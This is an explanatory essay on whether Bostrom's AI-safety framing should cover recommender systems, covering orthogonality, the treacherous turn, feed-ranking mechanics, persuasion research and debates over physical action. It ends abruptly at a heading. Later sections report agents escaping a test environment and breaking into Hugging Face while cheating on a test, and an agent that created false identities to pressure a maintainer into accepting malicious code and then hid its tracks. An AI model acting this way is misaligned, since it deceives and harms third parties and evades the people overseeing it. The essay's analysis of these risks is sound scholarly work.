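# Whether AI Safety in Nick Bostrom's Sense Should Cover Recommendation Systems

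## Bostrom's framing, recommender systems and the origin of the dispute

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who for many years directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), he argued that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. AI safety in Bostrom's sense is the work of preventing such a catastrophe. A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user from a very large stock. Recommender systems produce the feeds of Instagram and TikTok and the home page of YouTube.

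People disagree about whether AI safety in Bostrom's sense should also cover recommender systems. Opponents hold that the threat comes only from systems far more capable than a feed-ranking algorithm, and some add that a dangerous system must be able to act in the physical world. Supporters argue that the extreme pursuit of engagement (measured user activity such as clicks, watch time, comments and return visits) already harms people, and that nobody corrects it, although the operator (the company that runs the system) still could. They see this as an early form of loss of control, the state in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer correct or stop it. We can call this claimed early form proto-loss-of-control.

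### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom set out the main parts of his framing a decade before the book. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest people at almost everything, including scientific invention, sound judgement and dealing with others. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. Nor do corporations or the scientific community, which are not integrated enough to count as single intellects and do many things worse than one person does. The scientific community cannot hold a conversation, for example. Bostrom allowed that "superintelligences" confined to one domain were worth exploring, but set them aside. A recommender system that predicts clicks better than any human editor would, at most, belong in this narrower category.

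Bostrom (2012) begins his argument in *The Superintelligent Will* by separating intelligence from goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A search for the best plan can serve any aim, so a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. One objection is that a very intelligent machine would come to understand what is good and act on it. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, a system could be excellent at means-ends reasoning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence the goal they wanted. Bostrom thought a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island, would be easier to build in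 than anything like human values.

An agent is a system that chooses actions, including in new situations, because of their expected effect on a goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with nearly any goal. If the goal lies partly in the future, the agent can usually do more for it by still existing then, so it has a reason to keep itself running even if its designers gave it no wish to survive. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal, since a later version with a different goal would no longer pursue the present one. Energy, money and computing power are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom did not mean the thesis as a claim about machine psychology. He remarked that people have no "drive" to fill in tax returns, though doing so keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with their other aims. He also listed exceptions,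 such as an agent that might rewrite its own goal to win the trust of partners who can inspect it.

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could out-plan its makers and invent technologies they lack. He thought it quite possible that the first one would have no rival and could defeat any attempt to stop it. In his book he called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" and listed the "superpowers" that might produce one. If a superintelligence has that lead, a badly chosen goal becomes permanent. In his best-known illustration, a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips resists every attempt to alter the goal and converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. A well-meaning team could cause this outcome through a mistake in the goal. He also described a less obvious failure, a "false utopia" that people might judge desirable beforehand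 but in which things essential to human flourishing are irreversibly lost.

Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for a pattern that could keep people from noticing the danger in time. In the passage of the book that circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagined an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can please the sponsor only in ordinary ways, by giving helpful answers and earning money, and it does this better as it becomes more capable. Eventually it is capable enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. If it does not yet have a decisive strategic advantage, it may conceal the idea until it does, and then no one can stop it.

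Critics of social media will recognise the story's proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people actually want. The sponsor's happiness, as the machine pursues it, behaves like such a proxy, since pursuing it is harmless under weak optimisation and disastrous under strong optimisation. But in the same passage Bostrom also warned about drawing lessons from ordinary systems. He described years in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at civilians, followed by better engineering and fewer accidents, until the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. That conclusion is correct for weak systems but wrong for strong ones. By this reasoning, a well-behaved recommender system would be poor evidence that a superintelligence will behave well. Bostrom did not discuss the reverse case there, in which a present-day system does harm and its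 operator leaves it unchanged.

How bad an outcome must be is separate from what causes it. In an interview soon after Britain's AI summit of 2023, Bostrom told Florence Read of the magazine *UnHerd* that an existential catastrophe must have "indefinite longevity". A totalitarian surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, but the collapse of present civilisation might not, since another could rise in its place after hundreds or thousands of years. "AI safety in Bostrom's sense" can therefore be defined by cause or by outcome. If the field is defined by its cause, a superintelligent agent with the wrong goal, recommender systems plainly fall outside it. If it is defined by outcome, it includes any AI that could bring about extinction or permanent loss, and evidence is needed to determine whether recommender systems could do so.

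### What Bostrom wrote about ordinary algorithms

Bostrom has mentioned everyday algorithms several times, usually to distinguish them from superintelligence. In the abstract of his 2003 paper, he already called the ethics of superintelligence "quite distinct" from any problems of current automation and information systems.

Bostrom's fullest treatment of a recommendation system opens *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), a handbook chapter he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI. The chapter imagines a bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm has no information about race, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. In a trial with ten apparently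 equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it relies on the addresses of people who were born or used to live in very poor areas.

This algorithm judges applications and does not choose items for a user, so it is not a recommender system in the sense above, but the lesson Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew also applies to recommender systems. An algorithm that takes over work with a social dimension also takes on the social requirements of that work, such as transparency, predictability and robustness against manipulation, and somebody must be answerable when it fails. They noted that even if designers include an override, an official who would personally be blamed if the override went wrong has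 a career incentive not to use it and to let the AI take the blame instead. This is close to proto-loss-of-control, in which people could correct a system but in practice do not.

The chapter then draws the same boundary for machines with general intelligence. It describes the safety problems of AI within one domain as relatively easy to envisage, whereas a general AI working in many unforeseen contexts poses a "qualitatively different class of problem". Deep Blue is a middle case. Its programmers could not predict its individual moves, because a program limited to moves they could foresee would not have beaten the world champion. They could rely only on the tendency of those moves to lead towards a win. Similarly, the engineers of a recommender system cannot say which video a given person will see tonight, only that the choice will tend to raise a certain score. Unlike chess, however, recommendation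 has no agreed definition of success.

*Superintelligence* discusses the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. That day, a large investor started an automated program to sell futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency trading algorithms bought the contracts and passed them rapidly to one another. The selling program treated the resulting volume as a sign that the market could absorb more, and sold faster. Prices fell steeply within minutes. A blogger's *Book Review* (2026) quotes Bostrom's conclusion that automation contributed to the crash but also helped end it, because a pre-programmed rule suspended trading faster than any human supervisor could have. The need for such safeguards, he wrote, foreshadows a theme in the discussion of superintelligence. The example draws a lesson for AI safety from ordinary algorithms without making them one of the field's subjects.

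In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century and asked what good governance would then require. They expected its challenges to differ in many respects from those that dominate discussion of more near-term AI. Their list of issues that others had begun to explore includes autonomous weapons, surveillance, the fairness and transparency of consequential algorithmic decisions, and domestic regulation, but does not name recommender systems. Their method nevertheless starts from present-day priorities, and the paper gives no reason for dropping them. If someone thinks that a policy aim such as economic equality deserves emphasis *X* today, the method is to ask how the special circumstances *Y* of a world with superintelligence should change that emphasis, to some *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*).

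By the time of his interview with Read, Bostrom was impatient with the dispute. He spoke of "completely unnecessary feuds" between people with different worries about AI, and said that all of these worries had to be taken into account. He named the alignment problem (how to make a powerful system do what its builders intend) as a separate worry among them. He also raised some concerns related to recommender systems. He said that governments could use AI to analyse everybody's political opinions and send each citizen a customised message, and that a regime with such tools might make itself immune to overthrow. He also expected automated persuasion bots, and artificial companions that people might find very compelling and addictive. These remarks concern language models and state power rather than recommender systems, but they show that he did not think of AI risk only as a machine seizing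 control.

Bostrom did not rule recommender systems in or out of AI safety in any of these texts. Anyone who cites him for either answer is extending his reasoning to a case he did not discuss. His account of the book's purpose, in the archived interview *Letter from Utopia*, does not settle the question either. He wanted to draw attention to the idea that success in AI research could be the most important event in human history and could carry an existential risk, and to make enough progress on the problem that others could see specific research projects to pursue.

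### How a recommender system works

When a user opens an app, the recommender system has a fraction of a second to choose a few items from what may be many millions. The first step, called candidate selection, uses a fast method to narrow these to some hundreds or thousands, for example by collecting recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another common method represents every user and item as a list of numbers, computed from past behaviour, and fetches the items whose numbers are closest to the user's.

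A slower and more accurate model then estimates how the user would respond to each candidate. It may put out a probability that this person will click, another that they will like the item, and others for commenting, sharing or hiding it, along with an expected watch time. The system combines these predictions into a single number for user *u* and item *i*:

score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*u*, *i*) + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ(*u*, *i*)

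Each *p* is a predicted response, and each *w* is a weight that sets how much the response counts. The operator chooses the weights, and small changes in them can change the order of posts. For example, post A might have a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, and post B a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. If a like counts 1 and a comment 2, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.10, so A comes first. If the operator raises the weight of a comment to 5, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.19, so B comes first. The predictions are the same, but the operator now values comments more. If people comment mostly when they are angry, the new weights will favor posts that make people angry.

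The system sorts the candidates by score and usually applies further rules, such as spreading out posts from the same account, removing material that breaks the operator's policies, or inserting advertisements. It records what happens as the user scrolls, and engineers or an automatic schedule retrain the model on the new records, which makes the process a loop. The new data cover only items that the system showed, so the model learns little about items that were not shown. The data may also describe people whose wants have changed because of earlier recommendations. Such a change is called a preference shift, and in the records it can look exactly like a taste the user had all along.

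Engineers train recommender systems in three main ways, and the method affects how closely a system resembles the agent in Bostrom's argument. In supervised prediction, training adjusts the model so that its predictions better match users' recorded behaviour. The target is accuracy, so correctly predicting that a user will be bored counts as much as correctly predicting that the user will be gripped. Pressure towards engagement comes later, when the system ranks items by score.

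A bandit method learns from its own choices, like a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best while already playing them. In each situation *x*, the system usually picks the item *a* with the highest expected immediate reward, E[*r* | *x*, *a*], but it occasionally tries an uncertain item to learn how people respond. The reward might be a click or a minute of watching. The standard version assumes that the item shown now does not affect which situations come later, so it does not model how recommendations might change the user.

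Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. The user has a state, each recommendation can alter it, and the system looks for a policy that makes the whole discounted stream of rewards as large as possible:

E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …], with γ between 0 and 1

The number γ sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 the optimisation is myopic, because only the next response matters, and with γ near 1 it is long-horizon. Suppose one video brings a reward of 1.0 now and leaves the user in a state that yields 0.5 at each later step, while another brings 0.8 now and 0.7 at each later step. The myopic system shows the first video. With γ = 0.9, the later steps together count nine times as much as the present one, so the first video is worth 1.0 + 4.5 = 5.5 and the second is worth 0.8 + 6.3 = 7.1. The long-horizon system therefore shows the second.

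The formula gives the same result whether the user came back more because the second video was better and earned their trust or because it helped form a compulsive habit. A long-horizon system can therefore gain by causing a preference shift. A myopic system has no incentive to do this, though it may cause a shift by accident as its operator repeatedly retrains it. Operators also mix the three methods within one product, so an outsider who sees only the feed can rarely tell which method produced it.

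### "Near-term" and "long-term"

By the mid-2010s, researchers disagreed about which kind of AI deserved attention. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute described one group that wanted action against superintelligent machines even if they were decades or centuries away, and another that dismissed this fear as speculative and preferred to work on existing and near-future systems (Baum 2016). Baum thought nobody had to choose between the two. He compared a drone meant to kill terrorists that also kills civilians with a superintelligence meant to trade shares that physically attacks people. In both cases, a machine with one purpose has a harmful side effect, and the same technical research might help with both.

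A longer version followed in Baum (2018), *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, with a history of the two camps, which he named futurists and presentists. Early researchers expected machines with human-level thinking soon, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of an "intelligence explosion". When the predictions failed, most of the field turned to narrow systems and came to see talk of superintelligence as a threat to its respectability. The question reopened after deep learning made narrow AI useful and dramatic forecasts more believable, and *Superintelligence* gave those forecasts a sober philosophical form. On the presentist side, Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, called the existential worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", citing racism and sexism in algorithms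 that classify people and decide which advertisements they see. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Baum traced the dispute partly to ethics. If all lives count equally, then future lives count too, and there may be vastly more of them. People who reason this way compare transformative AI with nuclear war and global warming, and consider most present-day harms too small to include. Baum found this ironic, because campaigners against racial bias in the courts act on the same principle of equality. He proposed instead dividing people who pursue AI for its intellectual interest from those who pursue it to benefit society. The second group would include both futurists and presentists. This is a sensible basis for a coalition, but it cannot settle what belongs to AI safety, because people who want to benefit society may still disagree about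 recommender systems.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge called the apparent disconnect between the two sets of issues a mistake. They argued that people with long-term worries should look at the short term because research directions, policies and collaborations that begin now could affect long-term outcomes, and that people with short-term worries could use the others' forecasting and contingency work. On this argument, even a futurist who thinks recommender systems could never cause an existential catastrophe has a reason to care how governments and companies handle them. Another paper, *Bridging the gap*, borrows a device from law for the same end, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties settle on a practical measure without agreeing on the principles behind it.

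The attempts at reconciliation had limited success. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the Center for AI Safety published a short statement on the risk of extinction. Henrik Skaug Sætra, writing with a colleague in *AI and Ethics*, recorded the outrage of some AI ethics researchers at the attention existential risk was getting, and named Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker among a long list of critics. The tone has since softened in places. AlgorithmWatch, which works on present and immediate problems, accepts in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that long-term risks are serious, but refuses to make artificial general intelligence the sole focus. There is a separate literature on whether formally widening the scope of AI safety would help or harm the field.

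Part of the trouble comes from the labels "near-term" and "long-term." In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) collected definitions from the literature and found that authors were mixing four different things: capabilities (whether the system exists now or would be much more advanced), impacts (whether the effects come soon or far in the future), certainty (how well people understand the issue), and extremity (how large the harm could be). All four are matters of degree. Some authors switched from one to another within a single definition, using "near-term" for when a problem arises and "long-term" for how advanced the AI is.

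The confusion has led people to argue past each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey results suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument does not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was over how important and how tractable it is to work on the problem today. They also thought that researchers who treat "long-term" as a single package overlook the long-term impacts of current systems, such as lasting inequality or changed privacy norms. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, from the University of Cambridge, gives further examples, including language models that run fake online personas and corrupt the information democracy depends on.

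Recommender systems don't fit the old labels well. Their capabilities are near-term, since billions of people already use them. Their impacts could range from a lost night's sleep to a change over decades in how a society informs itself. Some alleged harms are more certain than others. Extremity is the hardest to judge, because a very large audience makes a harm widespread but not permanent, and Bostrom's definition requires permanence. Prunkl and Whittlestone focused most of their own work on the medium-to-long-term impacts of near-to-medium-term AI because they thought other researchers had neglected that area. A case for treating recommender systems as an existential concern would have to rest on impacts of that kind.

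## Must a dangerous system be able to act physically?

One argument for leaving recommender systems out of AI safety is that they cannot act in the physical world. Extinction involves people dying, and a takeover involves the power to coerce people who resist. Both require events outside computers, whereas a recommender system only decides the order in which people see other people's posts and videos. It has no robots, weapons or factories, so on this argument it falls outside the threat Bostrom described, whatever other harm it does.

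Some writers, though not Bostrom, have argued that even a superintelligence would be harmless as long as it stayed inside computers. They did not apply this argument to recommender systems, but if it is right, a program that ranks videos could hardly be an existential threat.

### The case that machines lack hands

In *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, a post for Discover magazine, Kyle Munkittrick (2011) answered a blogger who had listed ways an advanced AI might end human life, such as removing the atmosphere. Munkittrick asked how it would do that. He wrote that everyone who argues this way presumes an AI can interact with the world beyond computers, which in practice it cannot. In his example, Skynet, the military AI of the *Terminator* films, can start a nuclear war only because people irrationally switch it on for the first time inside the military network and link it to a fleet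 of armed robots. On a closed network, he argued, it would have been trapped. He added that an AI that launched the world's missiles would destroy the infrastructure that powers it. "I can't see how AGI [artificial general intelligence] gets hands," he wrote. He saw no reason to worry until robots did all the work in the economy.

*Robots will not achieve world domination* (Electronic Design, 2014) summarises a related argument that Timothy B. Lee made at Vox, partly in reply to Bostrom. Lee argued that machines rely on people for energy, raw materials and repair. Robots could in theory take over this work, but robots able to build, fix and supply every machine in the world would be enormously complex and would need still more robots to maintain them. Living things avoid this regress because cells can copy themselves, and Lee did not expect robots to have a similar ability soon. He also thought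 that power depends more on relationships than on intelligence. A plan to take over the world would need thousands of people to cooperate, and he saw no reason why a computer would be better at recruiting them than a human scientist.

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, reported that many prominent AI researchers found his views implausible, partly because the AI of the day could "barely guide robots to open doors". Improvements in robots weaken this objection more than they weaken Lee's, because Lee's concerns the whole chain of mines, power stations and repair shops that a working computer depends on.

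### Physical effects and physical equipment

The argument conflates the claim that a catastrophe must end in physical effects with the claim that an AI needs its own physical equipment to produce them.

The claim about effects is true of extinction. It is probably true of the permanent surveillance state that Bostrom mentioned to Read, since such a state would need police and prisons. It is less clearly true of his "false utopia", in which people might lose something essential without anyone using force. Even if we accept the claim in every case, it rules out very little, because people often act on what they see on a screen. They may vote, refuse a vaccine, or join a riot. A recommender system can therefore contribute to physical events, so opponents need the claim about equipment to exclude it.

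Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025), the text of a talk on why experts disagree about the danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes a scenario in which a member of a doomsday cult asks an ASI to design an exceptionally contagious and lethal virus and to help with making and releasing it. In this scenario, the main one in the talk, the ASI provides the knowledge and the cultist does the physical work. Nielsen does define ASI as systems that can outperform people at virtually any cognitive task "while also being able to act in the physical world", but he assumes this definition at the start so that the discussion can proceed. He does not argue that a system without physical abilities would be safe.

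Nielsen points out that people like this exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with real scientific expertise, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Their chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, but fell far short of what they intended. Nielsen worries partly that ASI would give such groups the competence Aum Shinrikyo lacked. He argues that the central issue is the power the technology confers, "whether that power is then wielded by humans or by out-of-control machines". Being able to build and operate things would add to that power, and Nielsen expects ASI to be very good at both.

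A recommender system falls outside Nielsen's definition whether or not it can act physically, because it is nowhere near outperforming people at most cognitive tasks. It might bring a group like Aum more recruits, but it could not design the weapon. Nielsen does mention social media when he discusses the reply that people could simply switch off a dangerous ASI. He doubts that society could easily turn off Facebook or X, even if they did more harm than good, because powerful interests have become aligned with them.

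### Bostrom's superpowers

*Superintelligence* addresses the claim about equipment most directly in its sixth chapter, which describes the "cognitive superpowers" an AI might use to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes from an online reading group, lists six. An AI could use intelligence amplification to make itself more intelligent, and strategizing to reach distant goals and overcome opposition. It could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. It could steal hardware, money and infrastructure by hacking. Bostrom's other two are technology research, which could produce military equipment among other things, and economic productivity, which brings in money.

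None of these abilities requires a body. An AI that was very good at social manipulation could get people to act for it, and one that could hack could use other people's machines. A blogger's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), gives hijacked military robots as an example and also mentions persuading whole countries to take a course of action. The AI might not need to be unusually persuasive, since employers get people to do things every day with money and ordinary social skill. A reader in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggested that ordinary social skill and plenty of money could probably get AI researchers to help, and that an AI might obtain the money through business or hacking.

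Bostrom saw some value in withholding physical equipment. In remarks that Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reproduces, he described two broad classes of methods for keeping a superintelligence from destroying the world. One is to limit what it can do, for example by denying it an internet connection or robotic arms. He thought this could help in the early stages of development but would not work for long, because the AI might trick the people guarding it into letting it out.

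*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument on a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology website, includes physical ability in a premise. According to this premise, an early superintelligence has the "cognitive and physical means" to bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control. The reconstruction cites the book's chapter on superpowers here. Given that chapter, the phrase cannot mean that the AI must have physical means from the start, because it could acquire them through people and their machines.

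The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed to ordinary crime as evidence that a system could be dangerous without acting physically. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, he observed that hackers, scammers and computer viruses have broken into important systems, stolen huge sums and caused massive failures. They have also used extortion, bribery and blackmail, all "purely via the internet". The criminals had bodies, but they did not need to be physically present to commit these crimes.

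Munkittrick anticipated the reply that an AI could trick people into helping it, and called it preposterous. He could not believe that very clever scientists would be conned by a program they had helped to write. Even if they were, he argued, a few deceived people could not open a giant factory that runs without human assistance from raw material to finished product, and nobody could restructure an economy overnight. This second argument is better, and the essay *Contra EY*, written against Yudkowsky's views, makes it more carefully. It grants that a team of AGIs would think faster than all of humanity and never need to sleep, but argues that they would depend on "imperfect human hands" for research and development until they could build their own advanced machines. The notes in *Superintelligence 8* record a more general doubt from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In a review of Bostrom's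 book, he criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

These objections give good reasons to expect a takeover to be slower and easier to notice than some stories suggest. If people have to order the parts and run the equipment for every experiment, they have a chance to ask what it is for. But a slow plan can still succeed, and Bostrom's treacherous turn describes an AI that behaves well for as long as it needs to. Lee's point about repairs counts more against extinction than against takeover, because an AI that relied on people to run the power stations would have a reason to keep them alive and working. Human rulers have always depended on other people to grow their food and carry their weapons, and some have held power for decades.

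Whether a system has physical equipment is a poor test of how dangerous it is. A welding robot in a car factory could kill the person standing next to it, but nobody thinks it could end civilisation. Bostrom considered a superintelligence extremely dangerous even if it could only send text. Recommender systems therefore can't be excluded from AI safety just because they lack physical equipment.

### How well AI persuades people

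When Munkittrick and Lee were writing, the idea that an AI could talk people into things was mostly speculation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The study first appeared in June 2026, and a later version adds a follow-up from September. It consists of four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

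In the basic design, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. The platform then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. Afterward, they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference, in percentage points, in final agreement between participants who talked to a persuader and the control group.

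The human persuaders included three skilled or experienced groups, whose best performers could win prizes of up to £1,000. The "selected laypeople" were the best of 1,154 people who had competed in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had held a median of roughly 10,000 conversations in their careers.

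| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. When each group was compared with the AI in its own experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed.

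The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 under the restriction. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

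In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants from the policy experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

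Lee's claim that a computer would be no better than a human scientist at winning people over now looks doubtful, at least for text conversations between strangers. But the study does not show that an AI could recruit thousands of people to help it seize power. Moving someone 13 points on a question of British policy is much easier than getting them to risk prison. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, attentive conversations are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

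They also caution that, across digital content, the number of times people see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is each time. Exposure can therefore matter more than skill in mass persuasion, and recommender systems control exposure. A mediocre argument that a feed shows to a hundred million people may change more minds than a brilliant one that reaches a thousand. But the experiments measured persuasion in conversation, so their results don't show what happens when someone scrolls past a post.

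### AI agents acting through computers and people

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave more direct evidence. In both, AI agents (language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) took harmful actions outside their assigned tests.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to a 2026 Epoch Times article by Jacob Burg and Jan Jekielek, the company had set an impossible task and relaxed some of its usual safety measures. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and at least 700 of them worked together to escape the test environment. In July they broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI attributed the intrusion to models resorting to "misaligned strategies" when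 faced with hard tasks. The agents did not need robots because they could act through other people's computers.

In the other incident, an agent tried to use a person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described it in August in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using agents based on seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning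 under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The refusal supports Munkittrick's doubt that intelligent people would be so easy to fool. But AISI said that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding, and that the outcome depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It also cautioned that its staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Some runs contained faulty instructions that made the agent treat the task as unsolvable by legitimate means, although in others an agent broke the rules when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not tell when, or whether, the agent understood that the people it was dealing with were real.

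Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagreed about what the incident meant. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thought the phrase "going rogue" hid human decisions, because people had asked the system to hack. She was more worried about people deliberately equipping capable agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, pointed out that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when those routes look useful, even though the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, noted that the recent incidents had different causes, but he thought that in each case nobody was monitoring the agents properly.

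The incidents show that software without physical equipment can break into other organisations' machines and try to manipulate strangers in pursuit of a goal, which is how Bostrom expected a superintelligence to begin. None of the incidents caused a physical catastrophe, and they do not prove that an AI could cause one.

### Newspapers, radio and planning

Opponents of a wider scope can reply that if influence through people is enough to make a system dangerous in Bostrom's sense, then newspapers and radio are dangerous too. Both have reached millions of people, and governments have used both to prepare their populations for war. Yet nobody calls either one an existential threat in itself or proposes that AI safety researchers study it. Opponents can conclude that the argument for including recommender systems is too broad, because it would also include every mass medium.

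Supporters might answer that a recommender system is a much more powerful medium. It chooses different items for each person, learns from the response and does this for billions of people, mostly without an editor reviewing the result. These differences are real and may justify much stricter regulation than newspapers face, but they are differences of degree. An opponent can accept all of them and still class a recommender system as a medium like radio, only more effective.

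The deeper difference between a radio station and the superintelligence in Bostrom's book is that the superintelligence does its own planning. When propagandists use a radio station to start a massacre, they choose the aim and the message, and they change their approach if the first broadcasts fail. The transmitter only lets them reach more people. If the police arrest them, it will not look for another way to continue the campaign. Bostrom's superintelligence works out which people could help or obstruct it, and when one method fails it looks for another. The agent in AISI's test did a little of this when it responded to the challenge to its code by covering its tracks and considering a new identity.

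It matters little whether a dangerous system has a body, because a system that can plan can act physically by hiring people, deceiving them or taking over machines. A system that cannot plan may have a great deal of influence and still do nothing to get around the people who try to stop it. It can still contribute to terrible harm, as critics say Facebook's recommendation system did in Myanmar, but the explanation will be different from the one in *Superintelligence*.

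Planning is a matter of degree, and recommender systems may fall somewhere in the middle. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes "weak pseudo-agents", systems that make some outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. One could build such a system from a huge number of fixed "if X, then Y" rules. A recommender system makes high engagement more likely, and it does more than follow fixed rules, since retraining changes how it ranks items. But it can still only choose and order items. Long-horizon recommender systems come closer to planning than myopic ones, because they take the user's later behaviour into account.

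## Is a recommender an agent, and what would losing control of it mean?

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thinks that recommender systems do not plan. He explained this view on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, after reading several popular arguments for worrying about recommender systems and finding none convincing. One was that work on recommender systems would also help align more advanced AI. Shah expected little such benefit. He wrote that the core feature of alignment is that the AI system "deliberately and intentionally does things" and creates plans in situations its makers have not seen before. He did not think recommender systems do this, so he thought anyone who wanted to help with alignment would do better to work on it directly.

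If Shah is right that recommender systems don't plan, they lack what makes Bostrom's superintelligence dangerous. They cannot make a treacherous turn, which requires a system to hide its plan until the right time. They could still do a great deal of harm, but Shah doubted the evidence for that too. A commenter told him there was an obvious reason for concern, because social media companies have an incentive to spend billions on systems that keep people watching. Shah answered that this reasoning was enough to raise the hypothesis, but not to conclude that it was probably true.

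### New feeds and new plans

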